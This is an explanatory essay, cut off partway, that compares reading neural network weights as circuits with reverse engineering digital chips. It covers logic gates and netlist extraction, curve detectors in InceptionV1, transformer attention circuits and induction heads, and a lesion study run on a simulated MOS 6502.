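# Reading neural network weights as circuits: how far the comparison with transistor chips holds

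## How a chip is read, and what a neural network offers the reader

Mechanistic interpretability is the field of artificial intelligence research that examines the inside of a trained neural network to work out how it turns inputs into outputs. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. People design the training procedure that adjusts these weights until the outputs fit the data, but nobody writes the weights themselves. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe this difficulty in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*: developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

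Reading a neural network's weights is often compared to reverse engineering a computer chip. An engineer without drawings of a chip can photograph its transistors and wires, copy out the whole circuit and work out what the chip does. Chips and networks both consist of many simple parts, and the behaviour of the whole follows from those parts and their connections. Whether the engineer's methods also work on networks depends on what makes a chip readable.

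### From a switch to an adder

A transistor in a digital chip acts as a switch, in which the voltage on one terminal controls whether current can flow between two others. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *CMOS Technology* (2017) describe the two complementary kinds that chips use. An n-channel transistor conducts when its control voltage rises above a threshold, about half a volt in a modern process, and a p-channel transistor conducts when its control voltage is low. The underlying physics is complicated, with currents that vary continuously, but designers can ignore nearly all of it if they use n-channel transistors only to connect an output to ground and p-channel transistors only to connect it to the power supply.

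The simplest useful arrangement is the inverter. It has one p-channel switch between the supply and the output, one n-channel switch between the output and ground, and a single input that controls both. A low input closes the upper switch and the output rises to the supply voltage, while a high input closes the lower switch and the output falls to zero. If a low voltage stands for 0 and a high one for 1, the output is always the opposite of the input. A small group of transistors that computes a fixed logical function like this is called a logic gate. Adding two more transistors makes a NAND gate, which has two n-channel switches in series below the output and two p-channel switches in parallel above it. Its output is 0 only when both inputs are 1, because only then do both n-channel switches conduct (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2017).

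NAND gates alone can implement any logical function, including addition. A one-bit full adder adds two binary digits, A and B, and a third digit carried in from the column to the right. The total is between 0 and 3, so it needs two binary digits, a sum that stays in the column and a carry that goes to the next column.

| A | B | Carry in | Total | Carry out | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | zero | 0 | 0 |
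| 0 | 0 | 1 | one | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | one | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | two | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | one | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | two | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | two | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | three | 1 | 1 |

A one-bit adder takes three inputs and produces a sum, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and a carry, which is 1 when at least two are. It can be built from nine NAND gates of four transistors each, or 36 transistors in total. Thirty-two such adders, each passing its carry to the next, add two 32-bit numbers. An engineer who finds these 1,152 transistors without labels can describe them as switches, as gates, as one-bit adders, or as a single unit that adds. All four descriptions are correct, but the last is by far the shortest, and reading a chip means getting to it from the description as switches.

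### From silicon to a netlist

Torrance and James (2009), in *The State-of-the-Art in IC Reverse Engineering*, described the procedure that their firm, Chipworks, used commercially. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, found much the same sequence in their review of 187 research papers on the subject.

The engineer first dissolves the chip's plastic package in acid, which leaves the silicon unharmed. The transistors lie at the bottom of the chip, beneath layers of metal wiring, as many as twelve in the chips Torrance and James were then opening. Engineers often cut straight through one sample to learn what each layer is made of and how thick it is. They then strip other samples layer by layer with chemicals, polishing or ion beams, keeping the surface flat and stopping at the right depth. Torrance and James estimated that a modern laboratory needed more than a hundred recipes for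 this.

Each exposed layer is imaged under a microscope. An optical microscope works for features down to about a quarter of a micrometre, but anything finer needs an electron microscope. Each image covers only a small part of the layer, so software stitches thousands of overlapping images into a picture of the whole layer. It then aligns the layers so that every vertical connection meets the right wires above and below.

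The next step is to mark every wire, connection and transistor. Engineers used to do this by taping photographs together and crawling over them on the floor. Software now does much of the marking, either by comparing pieces of the image with a library of known patterns or, increasingly, by using image-recognition networks. Tracing the wires from part to part then yields the netlist, the full list of the chip's components and the wires that join them. Simple rules catch many mistakes, since a working chip should contain no wire that ends nowhere and no output shorted to another.

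The Visual6502 project is an unusually clean example. The MOS 6502 was a 1975 processor that powered the Apple II, and close variants ran the Atari 2600 games console. James, Silverman and Silverman (2010), in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, photographed the surface of the chip, stripped it to the silicon and photographed it again. From the two images they drew the outline of every feature on every layer, and a program derived the netlist from how the outlines overlapped. They made 8 errors in more than 20,000 components and corrected all of them as they worked.

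Cox (2011), in *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, gives the number of transistors as 3,510 and describes the most convincing check. The team recovered the Atari's video chip in the same way, simulated the two chips together, and ran real Atari games on the simulation. According to NESdev Wiki's *The ChipSim Simulator*, the simulator needs little more than a list of transistors and how they connect. The behaviour came out of the wiring. (Jonas, in *What kinds of algorithms would it take for a neuroscientist to understand a microprocessor?*, has since used the 6502 to test the methods of neuroscience.)

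### From a netlist to an explanation

People can simulate a chip from its netlist and run Atari games on the simulation without understanding how the chip works. Reverse engineers call a raw netlist a "sea of gates", and Karadağ and colleagues describe how analysts find structure in it.

Analysts start by recognising gates, if the image software has not already done so. Two transistors in series below an output and two in parallel above it make a NAND gate wherever they occur, so a program can search the netlist for that pattern. They then use several clues to divide the gates into groups. Connections tend to be denser inside a module than between modules, and related gates usually sit near one another on the silicon. The bits of a single number mostly undergo the same operation, so the logic around each bit looks alike, and the bits often share control signals. Analysts can use these clues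 to recognise the 32-bit adder, which is one small pattern repeated thirty-two times along a chain of carries.

Once a group looks like an adder, the analyst can prove that it is one. A solver program searches for an input on which the group and a reference adder give different answers. For one bit there are eight cases to check. For two 32-bit numbers there are 2⁶⁴ pairs, too many to try in turn, but the solver can prove from the logic itself that the group and the reference adder agree on all of them. Control logic needs other methods because its next state depends on its present one. Analysts look for loops in the wiring and trace which states can follow which. Simulation on realistic inputs helps them work out how the pieces fit together, and so do documents. Torrance and James mention datasheets, technical papers, patents and even marketing material, any of which may contain a block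 diagram.

These steps are not fully automatic. Karadağ and colleagues found that published academic work deals mostly with chip generations introduced between 1999 and 2010, and that error-free extraction is not yet possible even for those. Yet almost all the algorithms for analysing netlists assume a netlist without errors. Some also assume that control logic forms a small, separate cluster, but in real designs feedback often connects control and data logic in one large cluster. For the last step, working out what the recovered algorithm is for, the only published method is manual analysis by experts. Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce key results from seven of the 187 papers. The 6502 shows that a small chip can be read completely, but we should not expect the same for a current processor.

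### Why the method works at all

The most important reason is electrical. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) explains it with an analog system. Suppose a voltage between 0 and 1 volt represents the brightness of a point in a picture, and the signal passes through a chain of blocks that each copy or invert it. Every real block adds a small error. The resulting voltage is also the correct voltage for a slightly different picture, so no later block can detect the error. The errors accumulate, and a longer chain gives a blurrier picture. An exact description of such a system would have to track the error in every block.

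Digital gates avoid this because designers set stricter voltage limits for a gate's output than for its input. A gate might have to accept anything below 0.3 volts as a 0, for instance, but produce less than 0.1 volts when it outputs a 0. Noise of up to 0.2 volts on the wire between two gates then does no harm, and the second gate outputs a clean level again. The voltages between the ranges accepted as 0 and as 1 form a forbidden zone, where the designer doesn't guarantee the gate's behavior. An engineer can therefore replace a gate by its truth table and ignore the voltages. The same is true of a circuit of any size, such as an adder, if every part obeys these rules and the wiring contains no loops. The whole circuit then obeys the rules too, and its truth table follows from those of its parts.

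The way people design chips also makes them easier to read. Most digital designs draw on a library of standard cells, so an engineer who has identified one NAND gate can find thousands more. The 6502 is an exception because its makers laid it out by hand, but it is also tiny. Designers split a chip into modules that they can specify and test separately, and although design software blurs some of the boundaries, enough of them survive to guide a search. The reader also usually knows roughly what to look for, such as an adder in a processor. Programmers had known the 6502's instruction set for decades before anyone mapped its transistors.

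### What a neural network consists of

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, which has little in common with a transistor. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron's output for a particular input to the network is called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the outputs of the layers before it.

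Three neurons are enough to reproduce the full adder. Let each of them receive A, B and the carry in, all with weight 1, so that each starts from the same total s, which is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Give them biases of 0, −1 and −2. Their activations are then

n₁ = ReLU(s), n₂ = ReLU(s − 1), n₃ = ReLU(s − 2),

and the two outputs are

carry = n₂ − n₃, sum = n₁ − 2n₂ + 2n₃.

For s = 3 the activations are 3, 2 and 1, which gives a carry of 1 and a sum of 1, as in the last row of the truth table. The network also produces the correct outputs for the other rows. It contains no gates, though, and neither output has its own neuron, since n₂ and n₃ contribute to both.

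The network also lacks the property that made the chip easy to describe, because it doesn't remove small errors. If B arrives as 0.1 instead of 0, with A at 1 and no carry in, the network returns a carry of 0.1 and a sum of 0.9. If the next column contains a single 1, it also produces a carry of 0.1, and the error continues through each following column that contains a single 1. Training may well produce networks that suppress small errors, since steeper functions do so, but the construction doesn't require it. In this respect, an activation is more like the brightness signal in the MIT example than like a bit.

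Current language models use a particular kind of network, the transformer, which handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, and the layers add to this vector as the computation proceeds. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, with some corrections for scale left out, the vector after layer ℓ is

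h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + (output of attention) + (output of the neurons),

so that at any depth the stream equals the original representation of the token plus everything that the layers have written to it so far.

The attention part of a layer moves information between tokens, using several attention heads in parallel. Each head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. How well the query at one position matches the key at another determines how much of the second position's value the head brings to the first. The neurons form a block called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which then works on each position separately. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are biases, and σ is the nonlinear function.

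Two features of this design have no good counterpart on a chip. A wire on a chip joins particular components, whereas a transformer's components all read from and write to the same stream, so in principle any component can affect any later one. Attention also links positions differently depending on the text, so part of the effective wiring changes from one input to the next.

### The two side by side

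The first half of the chip engineer's work is far easier with a neural network. Anyone who holds the model's files has every weight exactly, without having to dissolve or photograph anything. Together with the model's code, the files amount to a perfect netlist. Researchers can also record every activation on any input, change any weight or activation, and run the model again.

The most common experiment of this kind is ablation, which means switching off a component, or replacing its value with an average, to see what changes. In the three-neuron adder, setting n₃ to zero leaves seven of the eight rows correct. Only 1 + 1 + 1 goes wrong, with a carry of 2 and a sum of −1. A researcher whose test inputs left out that row would conclude that n₃ does nothing. Replacing n₃ with its average over the eight rows, which is one eighth, also causes small errors in the other seven, so the neuron's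 apparent importance depends on the kind of ablation. Barez and colleagues warn that in real models, an analysis can similarly find a genuine causal pathway and still miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

The second half of the work is where the network offers less.

| | Digital chip | Trained neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Engineers must recover them from images | The model's files contain them exactly |
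| Signals | Two levels, which each gate restores | Continuous values, with no guaranteed restoration |
| Repeated parts | Standard cells with known functions | Layers and heads of the same form, each with different weights |
| Boundaries | Modules that designers planned by function | No planned division by function |
| Statement of purpose | Specifications, datasheets, patents | A training objective |
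| Confirming a reading | Simulation, or proof for all inputs | Ablation and other changes, on chosen inputs |

The row on repeated parts refers to parts below the level of the architecture. The architecture does provide a rough diagram, showing the number of layers and the number of heads in each, but that diagram is the same whatever the model has learned. Below that level, there is no catalogue of standard parts to match against, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights would leave the adder's behaviour unchanged. A program could easily correct for that, but one could also copy the nine NAND gates into a network, one neuron for each, and get the same truth table from a quite different arrangement. Which arrangement a trained network contains, if it contains anything so tidy, depends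 on where training happened to end up. Researchers use the word "circuit" for a part of a network that carries out a particular task, though they do not agree on exactly what qualifies.

Because a neural network has no design document, some researchers prefer to compare it with software. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah likens a network's parameters to a compiled program, the machine instructions that remain when the source code is gone, and the architecture to the machine that runs it. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, he points out where the comparison fails. Software engineers turn their goals into source code and then compile it, whereas training goes from an objective straight to parameters, and "there was never anything like source code in the middle". A chip engineer therefore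 recovers a description that somebody once had, while a researcher studying a network has to produce the first one, with no guarantee that a short one exists.

### Silicon before the transistor

A more hopeful comparison places today's researchers earlier in the history of electronics. *The End of the Digital Age Mirrors its Beginning*, an essay by patrick0d on LessWrong, compares trained models with silicon as the physicists at Bell Labs knew it shortly before they made the first transistor in 1947. One of their samples had cracked while cooling and passed current in only one direction, which made it an accidental rectifier. Others smelled of phosphorus, which changes how silicon conducts even at one part in ten million, and smell detected it better than any instrument in the laboratory. John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley could handle and measure the material, but the ideas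 that would explain it, such as "depletion layers" and "positive holes", did not yet exist.

According to patrick0d, a model's weights are in the same condition. Researchers can see and alter every weight, which is more than the physicists could do with their silicon, but they do not know what terms the model computes in. On this view, the field lacks concepts rather than access, and is waiting for its own version of the "miracle month" of 1947.

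The essay is right about access, and its history shows that a puzzling material can quickly become an engineered one once somebody finds the right description. But that history is weak evidence about networks, because the essay chose a case in which physicists did find the concepts they needed. The physicists also had an advantage that may not carry over to networks. The same laws governed every piece of silicon they tested, so an idea that explained one sample would explain the next. Researchers have to examine the insides of networks to establish whether the same concepts explain two networks, or even two parts of one network.

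## The case that trained networks contain readable circuits

Researchers have already read small parts of a few networks, which is the best reason to think that networks can be read. The early examples come from InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and from some very small transformers. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), written at OpenAI, made the general case. It proposed studying single neurons, and even single weights, much as biologists study cells, at a time when most interpretability researchers wanted a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour.

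### Features, circuits and universality

In 1839 the biologist Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Modern biology keeps two of them, but the third, that cells form rather like crystals, turned out to be badly wrong. Olah and colleagues made three claims about networks in the same spirit and called them "deliberately speculative":

1. Features are the basic units of a neural network. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear, and it corresponds to a direction in the activations of a layer.
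2. Weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a set of features together with the weighted connections between them. Those that Olah and colleagues studied often had fewer than a dozen features.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when people train those networks on different tasks. This is the claim of universality.

A direction here is a weighted combination of neurons. In a layer with two neurons, n₁ by itself is a direction, and so is 0.6n₁ + 0.8n₂. Olah and colleagues mostly studied individual neurons, because many neurons in InceptionV1 each seemed to respond to one recognisable thing.

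If the claims about features and circuits hold, we can read a weight once we know what it connects. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cars. Its weights from window neurons are positive in the upper part of the area it covers, and its weights from wheel neurons are positive in the lower part. Because we know what these neurons respond to, we can read the arrays of numbers as a description of windows above wheels.

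Universality determines how useful such a reading is beyond one network. The physicists at Bell Labs could assume that what they learned from one piece of silicon would hold for the next, and universality would let researchers assume something similar about networks. Olah and colleagues imagined a periodic table of visual features if the strongest form of the claim is true. If it is mostly false, researchers will have to study a few important models one at a time. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described their evidence as anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in four vision models with different architectures, and a couple of simple features also seemed to form in models trained on pictures of places instead of objects. But these features come from early layers, where one would most expect vision models to agree.

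### Ten neurons that respond to curves

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examined ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. The network is convolutional, so it applies each neuron with the same weights at every position in the image. It was trained to sort photographs into categories such as breeds of dog, and nothing in that task required neurons that respond to curves. Yet each of the ten seemed to respond to curves at a particular angle, and together they covered most of the full range of angles.

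The researchers tested this in several ways. They had a program adjust an image until it activated a neuron as strongly as possible, and the result was always a curve. When they rotated photographs that activated one neuron, its activation fell and the neuron for the next angle became more active. They also drew artificial curves, some of which raised a neuron's activation 24 standard deviations above its average on ordinary photographs. Colour and brightness had little effect on activation.

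The results on natural images were less clear. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them. The strongest activations reliably came from curves, but strong activations are rare, and the weak ones had various causes. When the researchers weighted each level of activation by its size and frequency, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output, a share that would be unacceptable in a logic gate. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. That explanation may be right, as closer analysis revealed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had not labelled as curves.

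A barely visible change in a curve's angle or radius can also shift the neurons' activation by several standard deviations, whereas digital gates are designed so that small disturbances don't change their output.

The ten neurons also leave two large gaps in the angles they cover, which neurons that respond to two angles at once partly fill. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports further curve detectors in these gaps, found with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a layer's activations as combinations of a few features from a much larger set. The curve family was real, but listing its neurons missed some of its features.

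### From the weights to a handwritten copy

Olah and colleagues also worked out how the network computes these responses. A curve detector gets most of its input from line detectors and cruder curve detectors in earlier layers. Because the network is convolutional, an earlier neuron connects to a later one through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. Each weight gives the effect of the earlier neuron's activation at one position relative to the later neuron.

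When the two neurons respond most to curves at the same angle, the weights between them are positive along a curve and zero or slightly negative around it. The later neuron therefore activates when the earlier one has responded at each point along the curve. If the earlier neuron responds most to the opposite angle, the weights along the curve are negative. Suppose, to simplify, that the curve crosses five positions and every weight on it is +1 or −1. A curve at the later neuron's angle then adds 5 to its total, while a curve at the opposite angle subtracts 5, and the ReLU turns the negative total into zero.

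The pattern of weights rotates with the angle that the later neuron responds to most strongly, so a researcher who understands one curve detector nearly understands the other nine. This repetition is the closest thing in InceptionV1 to the standard cells of a chip.

The grids show the product of two sets of weights rather than the raw weights, because InceptionV1 passes the earlier layer's output through a narrow intermediate layer. The researchers multiplied the two sets together and ignored the ReLU between them. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) warn that such shortcuts can hide real effects. If an earlier neuron excites a later one in some images and inhibits it in others, the two effects can cancel in the product. The researchers also concentrated on the largest weights and did not know how much the many small ones matter.

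Researchers can test their reading of a network by building a new network from it. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set the weights of a new network by hand, using only their account of how curve detection works. In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah explained that a small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers. When shown artificial curves with a range of radii and angles, the handwritten neurons responded in approximately the same way as the originals.

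This test resembles the Visual6502 team's check on their netlist but is much less demanding. The simulated chip ran real Atari games, whereas the handwritten neurons approximately matched the originals on drawings and performed less well than them on colours and textures. The result shows that the researchers had found a curve-detecting algorithm similar to the network's own, though the original neurons may also do other things.

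Researchers can also edit a circuit and see whether the behaviour changes as they expect. InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. When Olah's team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right, as one would expect from the team's reading of the circuit.

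According to Olah, by 2020 the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. He added that nobody yet completely understood any non-trivial network. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve neurons but spent months, although they say they had grasped the basics at first glance.

Some neurons could not be read this way. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, are called polysemantic. If two connected neurons each respond to five things, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. Olah and colleagues suspected that networks represent more features than they have neurons, which they called superposition. Other researchers have since disputed their example of a car feature spread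 across dog neurons.

### Splitting an attention head in two

Language models presented a new difficulty because they have attention heads, which vision networks like InceptionV1 lack. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic started with the simplest transformers they could train. These had at most two layers and no MLP blocks, which the researchers left out because they had made much less progress in understanding them.

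Let xᵢ be the residual stream at position i. An attention head computes a query W_Q xᵢ, a key W_K xⱼ for each position j up to i, and a value W_V xⱼ. The match between the query at i and the key at j gives the score

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (W_QᵀW_K) xⱼ.

A function called the softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The head then adds the following vector to the stream at position i:

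Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ.

Engineers normally treat W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O as four separate tables because that makes the computation faster. But in these formulas W_Q and W_K occur only as a product, and so do W_O and W_V. Elhage and colleagues therefore split each head into two parts. The query-key part, or QK circuit, determines where the head takes information from, and the output-value part, or OV circuit, determines what it does with that information.

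A thought experiment by Elhage and colleagues partly answers the objection that the chip comparison fails because attention changes a network's effective wiring with each text. They imagine running a model twice, recording the attention weights in every head during the first run and forcing the model to use those weights in the second, whatever tokens it receives. If the model has no MLP blocks and we leave out some scaling, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens. The wiring therefore varies only through the attention weights, and fixed numbers in the QK circuits determine how the text sets those weights.

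In a one-layer model the two parts connect tokens directly to tokens. If W_E turns tokens into vectors and W_U turns vectors into scores for the next token, the two tables are

QK: W_Eᵀ W_QᵀW_K W_E

OV: W_U W_O W_V W_E.

The QK and OV tables each have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the QK table gives the attention score between the current token and an earlier one. An entry in the OV table gives how much attending to an earlier token raises or lowers the score of a possible next token.

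Elhage and colleagues used these tables to explain an odd kind of mistake. Suppose "keep" has appeared earlier in a text, and one head has learned to help predict "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". Its QK table links both "in" and "at" to "keep", and its OV table links "keep" to both "mind" and "bay". The head cannot store which preposition goes with which noun, so the same weights also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

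With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to knowing how a large database works, where the algorithm is clear but nobody can hold the contents in their head. A chip engineer looking at a huge number of gates has a similar problem, but also doesn't yet know what each gate is for.

### An induction head, step by step

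In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use what a head in the first layer wrote to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues found that their two-layer models used this mainly to continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, heads called induction heads raise the score of B.

In the sequence A B C A, each letter is a token, and the model has to predict the next one. At each position, a previous-token head in the first layer gives nearly all of its attention to the position just before. It copies the token from there into the current position's stream, in a form that later heads can distinguish from the current position's own token.

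| Position | Token at this position | Previous token, from the first layer | Does it match the A at position 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | A | yes |
| 3 | C | B | no |
| 4 | A | C | no |

The induction head is in the second layer. At position 4, its query comes from that position's own token, A. Its keys come from the previous tokens in the third column, so the query matches the key at position 2. If this match scores 5 and the other three positions score 0, the softmax gives position 2 a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or about 98%.

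The OV circuit now copies B, the token at position 2. It doesn't copy the A that the previous-token head wrote there, because it reads the position's own token. This raises B's score, and the model predicts B next, giving A B C A B.

The important step is the way in which the output of one head becomes part of another head's key, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition. If W′_O and W′_V belong to the previous-token head and eₜ is the vector for token t, then the score between positions i and j contains the term

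e(tᵢ)ᵀ (W_QᵀW_K)(W′_O W′_V) e(tⱼ₋₁).

This compares the current token with the token just before position j. If the product of the four tables matches each token with itself, the score is high when the two tokens are the same. A one-layer model can't make this comparison, because the key at position 2 would contain B but nothing about the A before it.

The two heads work together much as gates do in an adder. Studying only the previous-token head would show that it copies each token one place along, but not why. The induction head's attention pattern shows that it finds B, but the pattern alone doesn't explain how the head does this.

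Elhage and colleagues tested their account of induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help with such a sequence, yet the induction heads attended to the right positions. The researchers also checked the weights directly by calculating the eigenvalues of the relevant tables, which show whether combinations of tokens tend to raise their own scores, as copying and matching require. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both copying and matching. Such values are good evidence of copying, but the researchers point out that they do not prove it.

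A later correction fixed errors that a software bug had introduced into the diagram of how the heads in the two-layer model combine. The corrected diagram still showed the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The mechanism above is the simplest one that works, and trained models can add to it.

### From toy models to large ones

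Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the same heads in larger models. They suspected that induction heads do more than repeat exact sequences. If a head also accepts approximate matches, it could complete a pattern from similar examples or translate a sentence by finding corresponding words. Such heads might explain much of in-context learning, which they measured by comparing how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th.

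"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (Olsson et al., 2022) tracked 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly, usually between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and induction heads formed in the same period. Changing the architecture to shift when the heads formed also shifted when in-context learning improved.

This is strong evidence for small models without MLP blocks, in which Olsson and colleagues could also ablate the heads and trace the mechanism. In large models, their evidence that induction heads provide most in-context learning was only correlational. Because the weights of large models were much harder to analyse, they also changed the definition of an induction head, identifying the heads by their behaviour on repeated random sequences. This test shows that a head in a large model continues the sequence,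 but further analysis is needed to check whether it uses the same circuit as the heads in small models.

The missing MLP blocks are a greater limitation. They hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer, and Elhage and colleagues could interpret few of their neurons. Researchers now dispute whether that difficulty comes from the neurons or the methods. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do.

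### A compiled program or a chip

Despite using the word "circuit", Olah compares a neural network to a compiled program, and he extends the comparison to the network's activations and neurons. The first two columns of this table give his correspondences, and the third adds the nearest equivalents on a chip.

| Software | Neural network | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| Program binary | Parameters | Netlist |
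| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture | The rules by which transistors switch |
| Memory | Activations | Voltages on the wires |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature | A signal, such as one bit of a number |

Olah uses the comparison to explain how anyone could understand a network. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the size of an image or text, so nobody can understand a network by going through its inputs. Considering only realistic inputs doesn't solve the problem, though Olah once thought it did. Even realistic photographs vary in a huge number of ways, since almost any object could enter the picture from any side.

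Programmers can't test a program on every input, so they read its code, which is a finite description of what the program does with all of them. Chip engineers similarly use an adder's design to prove that it is correct without trying all 2⁶⁴ pairs of numbers. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does, and Olah hopes people can learn to read them.

To read a network's weights as a circuit, researchers need to know what the variables are. They can learn little from a weight without knowing what it connects, just as a programmer can learn little from the line y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Olah thinks this matters more than whether a network divides neatly into modules. A program written as one giant function is hard to follow, but one whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables would be far harder.

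He also has a reason to expect that features will often line up with neurons. Processors work on whole bytes, which favors storing related information in the same byte. A network's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which might similarly favor giving a feature its own neuron. Polysemantic neurons show that features often don't get their own neurons.

The chip comparison leaves out some of what the software comparison captures. On a chip, each wire carries one signal, so the engineer never has to work out which combination of wires represents a number's third bit. Someone who thinks of networks as chips may therefore overlook this problem, which Olah considers central. The software comparison also separates the parameters, which training changes, from the architecture, which people design, a distinction that a netlist doesn't make. Many different models can share an architecture,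 just as many programs can run on one processor.

In other respects, a chip is a better model than a program. The parts of a chip all operate at once, as the neurons in a layer do, while a program's instructions do nothing until the processor reaches them. The chip comparison also raises the question of why a simple description is accurate. Software engineers can rely on exact values because the hardware has already removed the noise. A neural network has no such guarantee, and the fragility of the curve detectors suggests that this difference matters.

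### Finding the relevant part

In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda summarises a conversation with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. Yona told him that reverse engineers rarely aim to recover all of a program's source code, which is extremely hard. Program files can run to hundreds of megabytes, and the skill is in finding the part that matters while translating as few instructions as possible.

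Yona gave the example of a copy of Photoshop that rejects incorrect serial numbers. A wrong number opens a pop-up window, so a reverse engineer looking for the check can set the program to pause at every instruction that opens one, enter a wrong number and see where it stops. The list of functions in progress at that point leads back to the check. Recognisable patterns also help. For instance, code that handles images and does a lot of floating-point multiplication is probably decompressing them. Yona said that beginners tend to follow every detail, while experts make educated guesses and examine the details only once they know where to look.

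Nanda based a plan for studying neural networks on this. Researchers would train a small model on a behaviour, work out the circuit and identify its distinctive signs. They could then search a large model for the same signs, and finding them would be suggestive evidence of the same mechanism. Induction heads fit the plan well. Elhage and colleagues worked out the circuit in two-layer models, and Olsson and colleagues used repeated random sequences as a simple way to look for it in other models.

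Researchers can learn something useful about a model without reading all of it, which makes the case for readable circuits more modest and easier to defend. How useful a partial reading is depends on the question. An engineer can find the code behind a pop-up by reading only a little of the program, but to show that the program contains no hidden function, they would have to check all of it.

Yona's shortcuts also depend on knowing how a program represents its data. Image files come in standard formats, so an engineer knows in advance what the code must do with them. Nanda's notes call this a big difference from neural networks, where finding the representations is much of the work.

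## Reasons to doubt that the methods carry over

Yona's reverse engineers already know a great deal about programs before they open one. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried to do without such knowledge. They studied the 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely, as if it were an unfamiliar brain. The standard methods of neuroscience produced plenty of results but did not reveal how the processor works. Interpretability researchers use several of the same methods, so they may run into the same problem.

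### Three games on a simulated chip

The idea came from a parable by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik about repairing a radio, which Brown (2014) retells in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*. In the parable, an engineer traces the radio's components and draws a circuit diagram, while a biologist gets a hundred radios, snips a transistor out of each one and checks whether the resulting buzz is statistically significant.

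Jonas and Kording ran three Atari games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) on a simulation that used the Visual6502 team's netlist, with its 3,510 switching transistors. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games and lacked the hardware for the controls, so each game started up and ran by itself. The simulation generated about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and the researchers could record or change anything in it. Anyone who holds a neural network's files has the same kind of access to the network, which neuroscientists have never had to a brain.

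Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like, because electrical engineering students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded instruction switches on other units, such as the registers, which each store one byte, and the arithmetic unit, which contains the adders. They wanted to know whether any of their analyses would lead from the transistors towards this description.

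### Removing one transistor at a time

To "remove" a transistor, they forced it to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| One | 186 | 5% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

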